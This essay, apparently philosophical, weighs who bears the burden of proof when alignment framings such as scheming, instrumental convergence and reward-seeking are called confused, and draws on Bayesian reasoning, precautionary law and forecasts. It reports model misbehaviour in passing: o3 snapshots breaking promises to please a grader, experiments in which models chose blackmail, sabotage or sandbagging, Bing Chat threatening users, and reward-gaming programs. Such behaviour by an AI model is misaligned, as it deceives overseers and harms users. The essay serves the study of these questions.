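# Who bears the burden of proof when an AI alignment problem is called confused

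## Framings, retirement and burdens of proof

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. The term is broad. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects definitions that place misalignment in a system's goals and others that place it in its behaviour, and remarks that a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would already qualify. Researchers worry most about a far more serious case, in which a capable system works against human control, possibly to the point of catastrophe.

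Some critics answer that parts of this worry are confused, rather than right or wrong, and that researchers should drop the problems instead of trying to solve them. This starts a second argument over whether the critic must show that a problem is confused or the people working on it must show that it is not, and over who prevails if neither can.

A framing is a way of stating a danger that specifies the concepts involved and what would count as a solution. "Prevent deceptive alignment" and "stop criminals from using AI to write malware" are both framings. A framing is confused if its concepts don't refer to anything definite in real systems, or if it conflates different things, so that no result would count as solving the problem. To retire a framing is to stop treating it as a problem to work on, fund or teach. A critic can do this without declaring the danger unreal. For example, they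 can retire "deceptive alignment" and still worry about harmful AI systems under another description.

### Three framings under suspicion

Scheming, also called deceptive alignment, is when an AI behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute grant that researchers have a definition of scheming but find no clear theory of what would count as evidence for it. In many of the experiments they review, researchers gave a model a goal, wrote a story in which blackmail or sabotage would serve that goal, and watched the model take that course. Deciding whether this is scheming or ordinary obedience to instructions requires a theory that nobody has spelled out. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) make the more basic objection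 that an AI has no true underlying goal, only a set of habits that different contexts switch on. People may find it convenient to sum up those habits as a goal, but on this view it is hard to say what a scheming AI would be hiding.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as power and survival. Thorstad objects that it bundles several claims: that power would help an agent reach most goals, that most agents will pursue power, and the much stronger claim that they will pursue it as far as permanently disempowering humanity. He points out that money would serve many of his own aims, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is milder. He finds at least an element of truth in the thesis but thinks it may predict little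 about an agent whose goals are unknown, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing its goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

Another disputed problem is whether an AI would seek its own reward. In reinforcement learning, a program gives a model's behaviour a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Some early writers on AI risk inferred that a clever enough model would come to want the score itself, and might seize control of the system that issues it. Critics reply that this inference relies on the connotations of the word "reward". The score is a tool for adjusting the model, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the model will care about it. A few critics go further and say that the whole field is partly founded on confused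 ideas.

### Solved, unsolved, false, confused

Researchers have since built a test for reward-seeking, which makes it a good case for examining what the charge of confusion amounts to. Reward-seeking was hard to test for because a model that pursues its grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues the intended task whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore defined it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained two copies of one model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other described the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping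 an explicit promise and finishing the job.

The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

This test lets us distinguish four verdicts. The problem is solved if developers have a training method that closes the gap between the two copies and keeps it closed in later models. It is unsolved if the gap exists and they have no such method. The claim that the model seeks reward is false if the two copies behave alike. The problem is confused if nobody can say what difference in behaviour to look for, which was a fair complaint about much of what people wrote before tests of this kind existed.

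Only a verdict of confusion is a reason to retire a framing. When a problem is solved, developers must keep applying the method that solved it, and an unsolved problem still needs work. The o3 figures suggest that finding a claim false is not a reason to retire the framing either, because the finding may not hold later in training. The gap was 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. Someone who had tested only the early snapshot could have reported, with some justification, that the model hardly sought reward, and would have needed to repeat the test later in the same run. When a framing is confused, there is no test to repeat, and more work of the same kind does not bring an answer closer.

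The repair changed what the framing describes. The definition that Højmark and colleagues use covers a model that heeds its grader for any reason, whether it values approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid modification, for example. This is quite different from a machine that seizes its own reward supply. A defender of the old framing can say that researchers made it precise, while a critic can say that they replaced it with a better one. Both descriptions seem fair, so a framing that is called confused need not stay confused.

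Research on ape language, which the title of *Lessons from a Chimp* refers to, shows that falsity and confusion can be hard to separate in practice. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams believed that they had taught sign language to apes, but they hadn't settled what would distinguish language from a good imitation of it. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then documented every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers, found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs, and asked whether Nim was signing at random until a treat arrived. After he published, funders withdrew wholesale. Terrace could show that the claim was doubtful only because he had first supplied the rival explanation that the field lacked. Summerfield and colleagues tell the story in their paper as a warning to researchers on AI scheming. They want that research to continue, but more rigorously.

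### Burden and standard

*Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury 2008) defines having the burden of proof as being rationally required to argue for your position or give evidence for it. A party with a heavier burden must give better arguments or better evidence than its opponent. An unequal burden matters because if the party who carries it fails, the other side wins by default, without having shown anything. For example, an accused person goes free when the prosecution's case falls short, although nobody has proved that person innocent.

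The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. FindLaw's legal dictionary entry *Standard Of Proof* ranks the three standards that American courts use. Preponderance of the evidence is the least demanding and applies in most civil cases. Clear and convincing proof is stricter, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which is required for a criminal conviction, is the strictest. The burden and the standard vary independently. Two regulators may agree that an AI developer must prove its model safe but reach opposite decisions on the same evidence, because one requires probable safety and the other near certainty.

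A burden of proof can also mean the practical job of persuading an audience that will otherwise keep its view. Who bears this burden depends on the audience, so it does not show who is right, and it can fall on someone whose belief is well justified. Dare and Kingsbury mention experiments by Jeremy Bailenson in which subjects tended to place the burden on whoever had started the argument; they add that a widespread belief about where the burden lies does not put it there. A researcher who warns a parliamentary committee about scheming has started the argument and will probably have to do the persuading, however good the evidence. At a workshop on scheming, the doubter may well have to do the persuading instead. Summerfield and colleagues describe most of the papers that report scheming as the work of a small, tight-knit set of overlapping authors, and in such a group the danger can come to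 seem the normal view.

### Believing, funding, restricting

Courts need a standard of proof because they must reach a decision. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation*, contrast them with critical discussion, where the aim is often just to raise or lower someone's degree of belief, and it need not matter whether that belief reaches a threshold. The dispute over confused alignment problems involves both degrees of belief and decisions, and people shift from one to the other. There are at least three decisions: whether to believe the danger is real, whether to fund research on it, and whether to restrict AI development because of it.

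Philosophers of science are familiar with the gap between deciding to believe something and deciding to fund it. In 1977 Larry Laudan distinguished acceptance from pursuit. Fischer (2026) explains in *Pursuitworthy Experiments* that accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means working on it, perhaps because it looks fruitful or because one hopes to improve it. Scientists can therefore pursue a theory without accepting it. For experiments, Fischer treats pursuit as a matter of economy, in which scientists weigh what they expect to learn from the work against the resources it will take.

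In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer propose that a person or group Y has good reason to pursue a line of research X if and only if doing so serves certain goals, Z. The formula is useful because disputants often leave out Y and Z. Whether scheming is worth studying depends on who would study it and why. A government institute that wants early warning of dangerous behaviour might reasonably say yes, while a philosopher of mind looking for a clean theory of goals says no.

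Retirement, in these terms, is a decision to stop pursuing something, and it can be a mistake even when the critics' doubts are sound. Šešelja and colleagues cite Hasok Chang's argument about phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. Chang holds that scientists sometimes abandon such objects without good epistemic (knowledge-related) reasons, and that phlogiston was still worth pursuing when chemists gave it up.

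Restricting AI development is a different matter again, because much of the burden falls on people who had no part in the decision. Suppose an official advising a government on scheming does not believe that AI models trained by present methods will come to scheme. She puts the chance at about 5%, having noticed how many of the experiments gave the model its goal. She can consistently support government funding for research on the question while opposing a cap on training new models because of scheming. Experiments with proper control conditions look cheap to her for what they would teach, and she would welcome the result either way. A cap would impose large and immediate burdens, and she wants stronger evidence before imposing them. Another official might think a 5% chance of disaster is enough to justify a cap, but that would be a disagreement about stakes.

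Other sets of answers besides hers are also consistent. A person may be convinced that AI systems will scheme and still refuse to fund research on scheming if every current proposal looks hopeless.

Of the three decisions, the charge of confusion matters most for funding. If no result would count as an answer, the money achieves nothing, except perhaps the conceptual work of finding a better question. The charge also affects belief, because if "scheming" refers to nothing definite, the official should have given no probability at all, rather than one higher or lower than 5%. A restriction might be unaffected, because a government can have other grounds for one.

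### Priors and likelihood ratios

Her 5% is a prior, the probability she gives to a claim before counting the evidence or argument under discussion. The likelihood ratio measures what a piece of evidence adds. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The two combine by a simple rule, with probabilities written as odds:

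posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A 5% prior that models scheme is odds of 1 to 19. Evidence that is four times as probable if models scheme than if they don't would raise the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%. Evidence that is equally probable either way leaves the odds unchanged, however alarming it sounds. Summerfield and colleagues in effect make this criticism of an experiment on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Researchers instructed models to answer dangerous questions wrongly and the models complied, but a model that merely follows instructions would have done the same.

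Priors matter to the burden of proof because people with very different priors can look at the same evidence and each think the other has failed to meet the burden. There are three main views of where the burden lies. The first is that whoever predicts catastrophe must prove it, and that a framing with muddled foundations should be dropped unless its defenders can repair it. The second is that whoever expects safety must prove it, and that developers must still show their systems will not cause a disaster even if a framing is in doubt. The third is that neither side starts with the burden and everyone owes reasons for what they assert, including the critic who asserts that a problem is confused. Dare and Kingsbury recommend something close to this third view for inquiries that aim at truth.

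## The view that whoever predicts catastrophe must prove it

The basic reason for putting the burden of proof on whoever predicts catastrophe is that such predictions are easy to make and hard to refute. If all of them were accepted until someone disproved them, critics would never finish refuting them, and governments would act on whichever dangers nobody had yet found time to examine.

Richard Ngo took this position in the comments on *AGIs as collectives* (2020), his essay on groups of cooperating AI systems. Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, held that most kinds of advanced AI are probably unsafe, for many separate reasons. Ngo replied that almost all arguments are bad, and that arguments about the future are especially prone to fail because making them requires inventing new concepts. He would give an argument a moderate probability only after people had put significant work into examining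 its assumptions and the ways it might be wrong. When Dai suggested that they disagreed about priors and the burden of proof, Ngo agreed and placed the burden on whoever proposes a mechanism by which the world might end. He thought Dai's claim especially bold because it covered even AI systems that try to do what their operators want.

Ngo also asked for clearer concepts, which bears more directly on the charge of confusion. Dai had written that we need to make progress in "metaphilosophy", and Ngo wondered what solving it would mean. He said that someone living a thousand years ago might have insisted that progress in "metatheology" mattered most, or that the corruption of honour was an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). He thought that to show we are better placed, we would have to describe our concepts more clearly than that person could have described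 theirs. Ngo admitted that this might be too high a target.

Whoever bears the burden of proof also has to do the work. Dai offered to revise his arguments if Ngo would point out where they failed to convince him. Ngo was reluctant because a similar exchange with a researcher much closer to his own views had taken a huge amount of time, and because the revisions would fix only the problems he happened to spot. He wanted Dai to write up one argument properly. That seems a reasonable request from a critic facing a list of thirty items, but it only settles who should do the writing, since a danger can be real even if the person who noticed it never writes the paper.

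### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad applies the same demand to a single argument and works through it in detail. The argument comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It holds that people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so; that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; that some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans; and that this will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity. Thorstad thinks the steps about difficulty and power-seeking depend on instrumental convergence, and he gives names to the three claims bundled into it:

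- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal Realization does not imply Goal Pursuit, because an agent usually has several goals and may not sacrifice the others for one. Goal Pursuit also doesn't specify how much power an agent would seek. Most people want a salary, but hardly anyone wants permanent control over humanity. Carlsmith's conclusion requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and because that claim is much stronger than the others, Thorstad says it needs "a correspondingly strong argument".

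Thorstad first considers an informal argument that developers will deploy misaligned agents and that misaligned agents would take power. There are plenty of small examples of misalignment. One program, rewarded for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts these examples but points out that catastrophe requires a more specific and severe kind of misalignment. The agent would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value some other goal so highly that it outweighed that harm. He says that no existing example is nearly that severe and that many involve very simple systems.

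He adds that language models are much better at understanding what people mean. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave moral reasons. This is the weakest part of his case, because a scheming model would have given the same answer. The answer suggests that the model would not misread the instruction, but it is almost no evidence about whether the model is scheming.

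The formal argument is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They imagine an agent moving between states, each of which carries a reward, and ask what the agent would do if the rewards were shuffled among the states. Suppose the agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state for good, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be distributed among these three states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them and a state in the room gets it in the other four, so a patient agent prefers the room in four cases out of six. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

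Thorstad replies that keeping options open falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that little argument supports the conjecture connecting the two. He also shows that the result depends heavily on how states are counted. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has twenty states and the room still has two, the highest reward lies in Dreamland in 20 cases out of 22. Either developers can make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat Dreamland as another form of shutdown. In that case, we can learn little from counting states about whether the agent would avoid shutdown.

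His last objection is that training does not randomize an agent's values. A man who would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her did not get that preference by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the man's options multiplies the ways he could behave badly but does not make him much more likely to do so. The same objection applies to the counting argument for scheming, which holds that training will probably produce a schemer because so many schemers are possible.

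I find these objections to the theorem convincing, but Thorstad may be asking for more than Carlsmith needs. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a claim about what a wide range of agents would probably do, whereas Carlsmith's premise is only that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans. One such system would be enough for a catastrophe if it succeeded. A defender could give up the claim about a wide range of agents, but would then have to explain why we should expect developers to build a dangerous one.

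On policy, Thorstad mentions Britain's 2023 summit on AI, more than $600 million in funding for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, and California's AI safety bill SB 1047. He says that concern on this scale needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that the failure of the leading arguments makes it more urgent to find one, but he does not say that governments should stop worrying in the meantime.

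### After an argument fails

By 2024 some critics inside the field had gone further, saying that alignment research rested partly on confused ideas and that anyone who had raised their estimate of the danger because of those ideas should lower it again. If the official had moved from 5% to 17% on evidence that turns out to be equally likely whether or not the danger is real, she should go back to 5%. She should also reconsider any position she based on the higher figure, such as support for a law that treats scheming as probable.

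These critics did not claim that alignment was easy. They still worried about governments misusing AI and about people deliberately turning models into autonomous agents, and they still wanted developers to test for scheming. But they denied that every failed argument has a sound version still to be found, since sometimes the original intuition is just wrong. This is a useful warning against defenders who answer every refutation by promising a better argument. However, the critics considered the idea that AI would seek reward one of the most confused, and two years later researchers had a working test for a version of it.

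Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, look for a single sound argument for existential risk from AI, one whose premises are true and whose conclusion follows from them. The first premise of the standard argument, as they reconstruct it, is that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans in almost every field) is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. An AI that escapes human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and reconsider it. The orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

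This is a charge of confusion in the strict sense, namely that the argument conflates two different things. Müller and Cannon illustrate it with an imaginary superhuman program that plays the board game Go. Believers in the standard argument expect the program to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon cannot see why it would realise the first two things and not the third.

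Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips considering whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing the two is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has. It can consider the idea that killing everyone is bad, but by its own standard the idea is false, and greater intelligence does not make anyone more likely to believe something false. Häggström leaves some questions open in case some moral facts do not depend on anyone's goals.

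His reply works for an AI that has one fixed goal. Belrose and Pope would say that the systems people actually build have no such goal, so the defender would then have to prove that they do.

Müller and Cannon also invited criticism of their paper in an online discussion, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. One commenter pointed out that few people believe superintelligent AI would definitely escape human control; the common belief is that it could. Müller and Cannon conceded that certainty might not be necessary and that the argument would then take a different form. This is a large concession, because calling something a risk means saying it might happen, and a person can have good grounds for that without a proof. Müller has said he would also accept a valid argument whose premises have decent inductive support, which is a fairer standard.

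Another commenter complained that the paper did not prove that there is no existential risk. Müller and Cannon answered that they had not tried to prove this and were only examining the best argument that there is one. In the paper, they allow that they may be wrong and call the risk "worth investigating" because so much is at stake. So they put the burden of proof about what to believe on the person who predicts catastrophe, but they do not conclude that research should stop.

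### What governments owe their citizens

This view is most persuasive when applied to restrictions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the open release of AI models disadvantages everyone who would have used them. It must be able to explain why, and a forecaster's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe is not enough.

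They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to use a physical model, as an astronomer can, but there is no comparable model of technological progress and politics. The third is personal judgement, on which people differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

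Track records do not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1%. She would vastly exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk, but under a common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to distinguish her reliably from a forecaster without this habit.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden of proof is asymmetric. Advocates use high estimates of existential risk to justify policies that restrict freedom, so the advocates must defend those estimates and answer the suspicion that they are inflated. Low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone used them to justify restrictions. The argument's advantage is that it does not depend on the danger being improbable, since citizens who do not share the forecasters' priors are owed reasons even if the forecasters are right. But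 Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting existential risk as an academic activity, and nothing they say about restrictions shows that a research problem is confused.

Their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is weaker. A reader objected below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently say what would increase it. They also advise governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked whether those policies should not also help if the risk is high. The principle about freedom has a further problem, because reasonable people can also reject the belief that advanced AI is safe, and they may have to live with the consequences if it isn't.

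### Extraordinary claims

Ngo and Thorstad both echo a maxim that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous: extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In terms of probability, an extraordinary claim has a very low prior, and extraordinary evidence has a very high likelihood ratio. If a claim has a prior of 0.1%, its odds are 1 to 999, and it takes a likelihood ratio of 999 to make it as likely as not. From the official's 5%, a ratio of 19 is enough. Several modest findings can together provide strong evidence. Five independent findings, each four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, have a combined ratio of 1,024.

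Understood this way, the maxim is just arithmetic and doesn't determine which claims are extraordinary. Anyone who uses it to place the burden of proof on the other side has assumed the low prior that the other side disputes. Dai made this point in reply to Ngo, and thought it fairly ordinary to expect unprecedented danger from superhuman AI, because it would be more powerful than anything the world has seen and the damage that civilisation risks doing to itself has grown with civilisation's power.

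Dai compared Ngo to someone who argues, before the nuclear age, that nuclear weapons probably won't increase the risk of global devastation, because such devastation would be unprecedented and nobody wants it. The only danger this person accepts is that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, because the argument for it is well developed, and so they recommend building only bombs that cannot do that. The comparison works because the person follows Ngo's rule and still misses the danger of nuclear war.

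The lack of precedents is a problem for both sides. If no past events resemble extinction by AI closely enough to support an estimate of 10%, it is hard to see how they could support an estimate of one in a million. But Dai's trend supports only the general claim that very powerful technology is dangerous. The claim that AI will cause a catastrophe through a particular mechanism, such as scheming, must be less probable than the claim that it will cause one somehow. Someone can therefore reasonably start with a high prior for danger from AI and still need to argue for deceptive alignment. The maxim also can't be applied to a claim that is actually confused, because such a claim has no prior to start from, so Ngo's demand for clear concepts has to be met first.

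### Safety and proof in advance

Refuting an argument for danger does not show that AI is safe. Few of the critics in this section would deny this, but it is easy to mistake a failure to prove danger for evidence of safety. A refutation returns people to their priors, and someone who gave catastrophe a 30% chance before hearing the argument will still be worried.

The failure of many arguments for a claim can be evidence against it if people have searched hard for a good one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone would have found a convincing argument by now if AI systems are going to scheme, and a 10% chance that someone would have found a convincing but wrong one if they are not. The probability of finding no convincing argument is then 40% if they will scheme and 90% if they won't. With these invented figures, the official's estimate would fall from 5% to about 2.3%, which is hardly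 a reason to stop looking.

A more serious objection is that proof may be impossible to provide before the event. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late. They also describe asteroid impacts as a case in which people have met the burden in time. Nobody has directly observed an impact of the largest kind, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often a catastrophic one occurs.

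AI researchers also have small failures to study, including the program with the bucket on its head and the o3 snapshots that broke their promises. But they do not know how small failures relate to large ones. The o3 effect grew several-fold within a single training run, which is a reason to doubt simple extrapolation. Parts of the case for danger can still be tested in advance. For example, researchers can check whether agents give up their other aims to gain power in a simulated company, though they cannot check whether the same agents would disempower humanity.

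People who put the burden of proof on the predictor can make it fair by saying beforehand what evidence would satisfy them. Thorstad partly does this by asking for specific assumptions about how an AI system learns and what environment it trains in. If nothing short of the catastrophe would count as proof, those who expect safety will win the argument however dangerous AI is.

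## The view that whoever expects safety must prove it

The opposite view is that people who expect advanced AI to be safe have to show that it will be, and that everyone else may treat it as dangerous until they do. Some defenders of this view think that most of the minds we could build would be dangerous. Others think that sceptics have no convincing account of how humanity will survive. A third argument is that fairness requires whoever creates a risk for other people, and knows most about it, to justify it, whether or not the danger is likely.

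### Most possible minds

Suppose someone shows you a map of the Earth and tells you that the most distant Earth-sized planet in the galaxy looks exactly like it. You know nothing about that planet, but you can be confident that this is wrong, because oceans and continents can take an enormous number of shapes and the map shows only one. Planets do not form at random, and Earth does look like this, but these facts make little difference.

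Some defenders think AI is a similar case. Writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom considered the whole range of minds and goals a machine could have, and came to think that only a small part of it would be safe for humans. If they are right, a person who says AI will turn out fine by default must give a reason, like the person with the map.

Critics reply that the argument is circular. Researchers know some things about goals, such as that an agent with unlimited, large-scale goals would want power as a means. But they do not know enough about goal-like behaviour in general to say that nearly all of it ends in disaster. To conclude that, a defender has to assume what the argument was supposed to establish, that goals are normally unlimited and concerned only with outcomes. Coherence theorems might independently support this assumption. They show, roughly, that an agent whose choices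 are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising a single quantity. But critics have also disputed this use of the theorems.

The analogy also depends on how specific the map is. If someone had said only that the distant planet has mountains, we would have no particular reason to doubt it. People who disagree about the danger of AI disagree about whether an AI that humans can live with is as rare as an exact copy of the Earth or as common as a planet with mountains. Finding out what training produces would help. Similarly, if geologists worked out how continents form, they could say how common Earth-like maps are, and nobody would need to argue about the burden of proof.

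The charge of confusion is especially damaging to the argument that safe goals are only a small part of the range of possible goals. If Belrose and Pope are right that an AI has no true underlying goal, there is no such range to measure, and the argument makes no sense. Anyone who relies on it must first defend the concept of a goal, so they cannot use it to place the burden of proof on a critic who attacks that concept.

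### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They start from a simple argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. By destruction they mean extinction, near-extinction or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years. They find four main ways in which the argument could fail:

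- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI systems from becoming powerful enough.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them powerful enough.
- Alignment: the systems become powerful enough, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Sceptics usually attack stories about AI destroying humanity as speculative. Cappelen and colleagues want sceptics to say how humanity will survive, and they argue that stories about survival are speculative too. A ban on AI would have to hold everywhere for thousands of years, although every country would gain by breaking it. Oversight would have to be almost perfect, because small risks add up. If AI systems had an independent 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the chance over a thousand years would be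 about 63%. The same arithmetic applies to nuclear weapons and any other lasting danger, so a sceptic could fairly ask for a shorter period.

Sceptics might answer that "superintelligence" is a confused idea, because intelligence consists of many abilities that may not add up to a single quantity a machine could have more of than we do. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the danger does not require superintelligence. Millions of AI systems no cleverer than people, in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, could come into conflict with humans and destroy them. This answers the charge of confusion well, because the danger remains even if the sceptics are right about "superintelligence".

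They then turn the four stories into a rough probability. One of their imaginary forecasters gives a technical plateau a 10% chance. If that fails, she gives a ban 20%; if that fails too, she gives alignment 50%; and if everything else has failed, she gives oversight 40%. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216

Her estimate is therefore about 22%. A forecaster who gives each story a 50% chance gets 6.25%. To get below 1%, she would have to give each story more than about 68%. The method allows for a lot of disagreement. For someone who gives each story between 5% and 25%, the preprint reports a range of 24% to 81%, although the lower figure should be about 32%.

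This arithmetic doesn't decide who has the burden of proof, since the chances of survival and destruction must add up to 100% whichever we estimate first. But possibilities that nobody has thought of count as survival if we list the steps to destruction, as Carlsmith does, and as destruction if we list the ways to survive. Vredenburgh, one of several philosophers who published commentaries on the paper, describes its method as starting by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for outcomes in which something saves us.

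Dung (2025) objects in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* that the list is incomplete. For example, there might be many superhuman AI systems, and the aligned ones might restrain the others. Adding this as a fifth story with a 30% chance would reduce the first forecaster's estimate from 22% to 15%. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons he might not, such as illness or a better party. It would be odd if he stayed away for a reason not on the list. We can make a good list for parties because we have seen many people miss them, but we have no such experience of civilisations surviving superhuman AI.

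Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, raises a different difficulty, which is how someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another should estimate the probability of destruction. He argues that the probability is then higher than it first appears, because of how the four layers of safety relate to each other. Two people trying to express complete ignorance can reach different answers. One who gives each layer an even chance of failing gets 6.25%, while one who treats the four survival stories and destruction as five equally likely outcomes gets 20%. Thorstad made much the same objection to counting an agent's possible states.

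Rory Svarc, another commentator, objected, much as Thorstad does, that AI systems might want some power but not enough to destroy us. Nation-states, for example, often have conflicting goals but do not usually annihilate each other. Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic, but they point out that states deter each other because they are comparably strong, and humans might not be as strong as superhuman AI. They add that instrumental convergence is only one of their reasons for doubting alignment, and that it needs to lower the chance of success by only a few percentage points.

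This reply makes their argument harder to refute but less useful to someone defending a framing. Suppose a critic proved that instrumental convergence was confused, and the first forecaster then raised her probability of alignment from 50% to 55%. Her probability of destruction would fall only from 21.6% to 19.4%. She would still have good reason to worry about AI, but no reason to keep working on instrumental convergence.

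### Who creates the danger and who knows about it

Regulators have often ignored early warnings because nobody could prove that a product caused harm. By the time scientists established the link between asbestos and lung disease, for example, it was too late to prevent much of the damage. Precautionary principles are a response to cases like this, and they vary in strength, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread went further and placed the burden of proof on the proponent of a dangerous activity.

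*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the stronger version. Sachs thinks that when a product seriously threatens health or the environment, the law should presume in favour of regulation, and the firm that wants to sell the product should have to overcome that presumption. American law already does this for new medicines, which the Food and Drug Administration reviews before they go on sale. But when Sachs wrote, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove an "unreasonable risk" before restricting most industrial chemicals. The law required no routine assessment of their risks, and even basic toxicity data were lacking for the vast majority of chemicals in cookware, toys and other everyday goods.

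The comparison shows why the burden of proof affects how much anyone knows about a product's safety. A firm that must show its product is safe has a reason to study it, while a firm that may sell the product until someone else proves harm has a reason not to. The firm that bears the burden has to prove safety only to the standard the law sets, not with the absolute certainty that critics sometimes suppose is required.

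In 1995, the International Court of Justice refused New Zealand's request to reopen a case about French nuclear tests in the Pacific. Judge Christopher Weeramantry observed in his dissent that a country complaining of irreversible environmental damage may find it hard to prove its case, because the country responsible may hold most of the information. He saw the precautionary principle as the law's answer to this difficulty.

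AI developers are in a similar position to France. They know how they trained their models and what went wrong in internal tests, and outsiders mostly do not. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the precautionary principle to AI. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large the risk is. This duty falls on governments, which could fulfil it by making developers prove that their models are safe or by regulating AI in some other way.

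Vredenburgh finds the principle hard to apply in practice to a danger that builds up slowly, since each year of AI development may add too little risk to justify a ban. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political difficulty, but reply that the total risk must at some point pass the level the principle allows, and that each year of development makes AI harder to give up. Both points seem right, but a government would still have to recognise when the risk had reached that level.

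### Waiting for evidence

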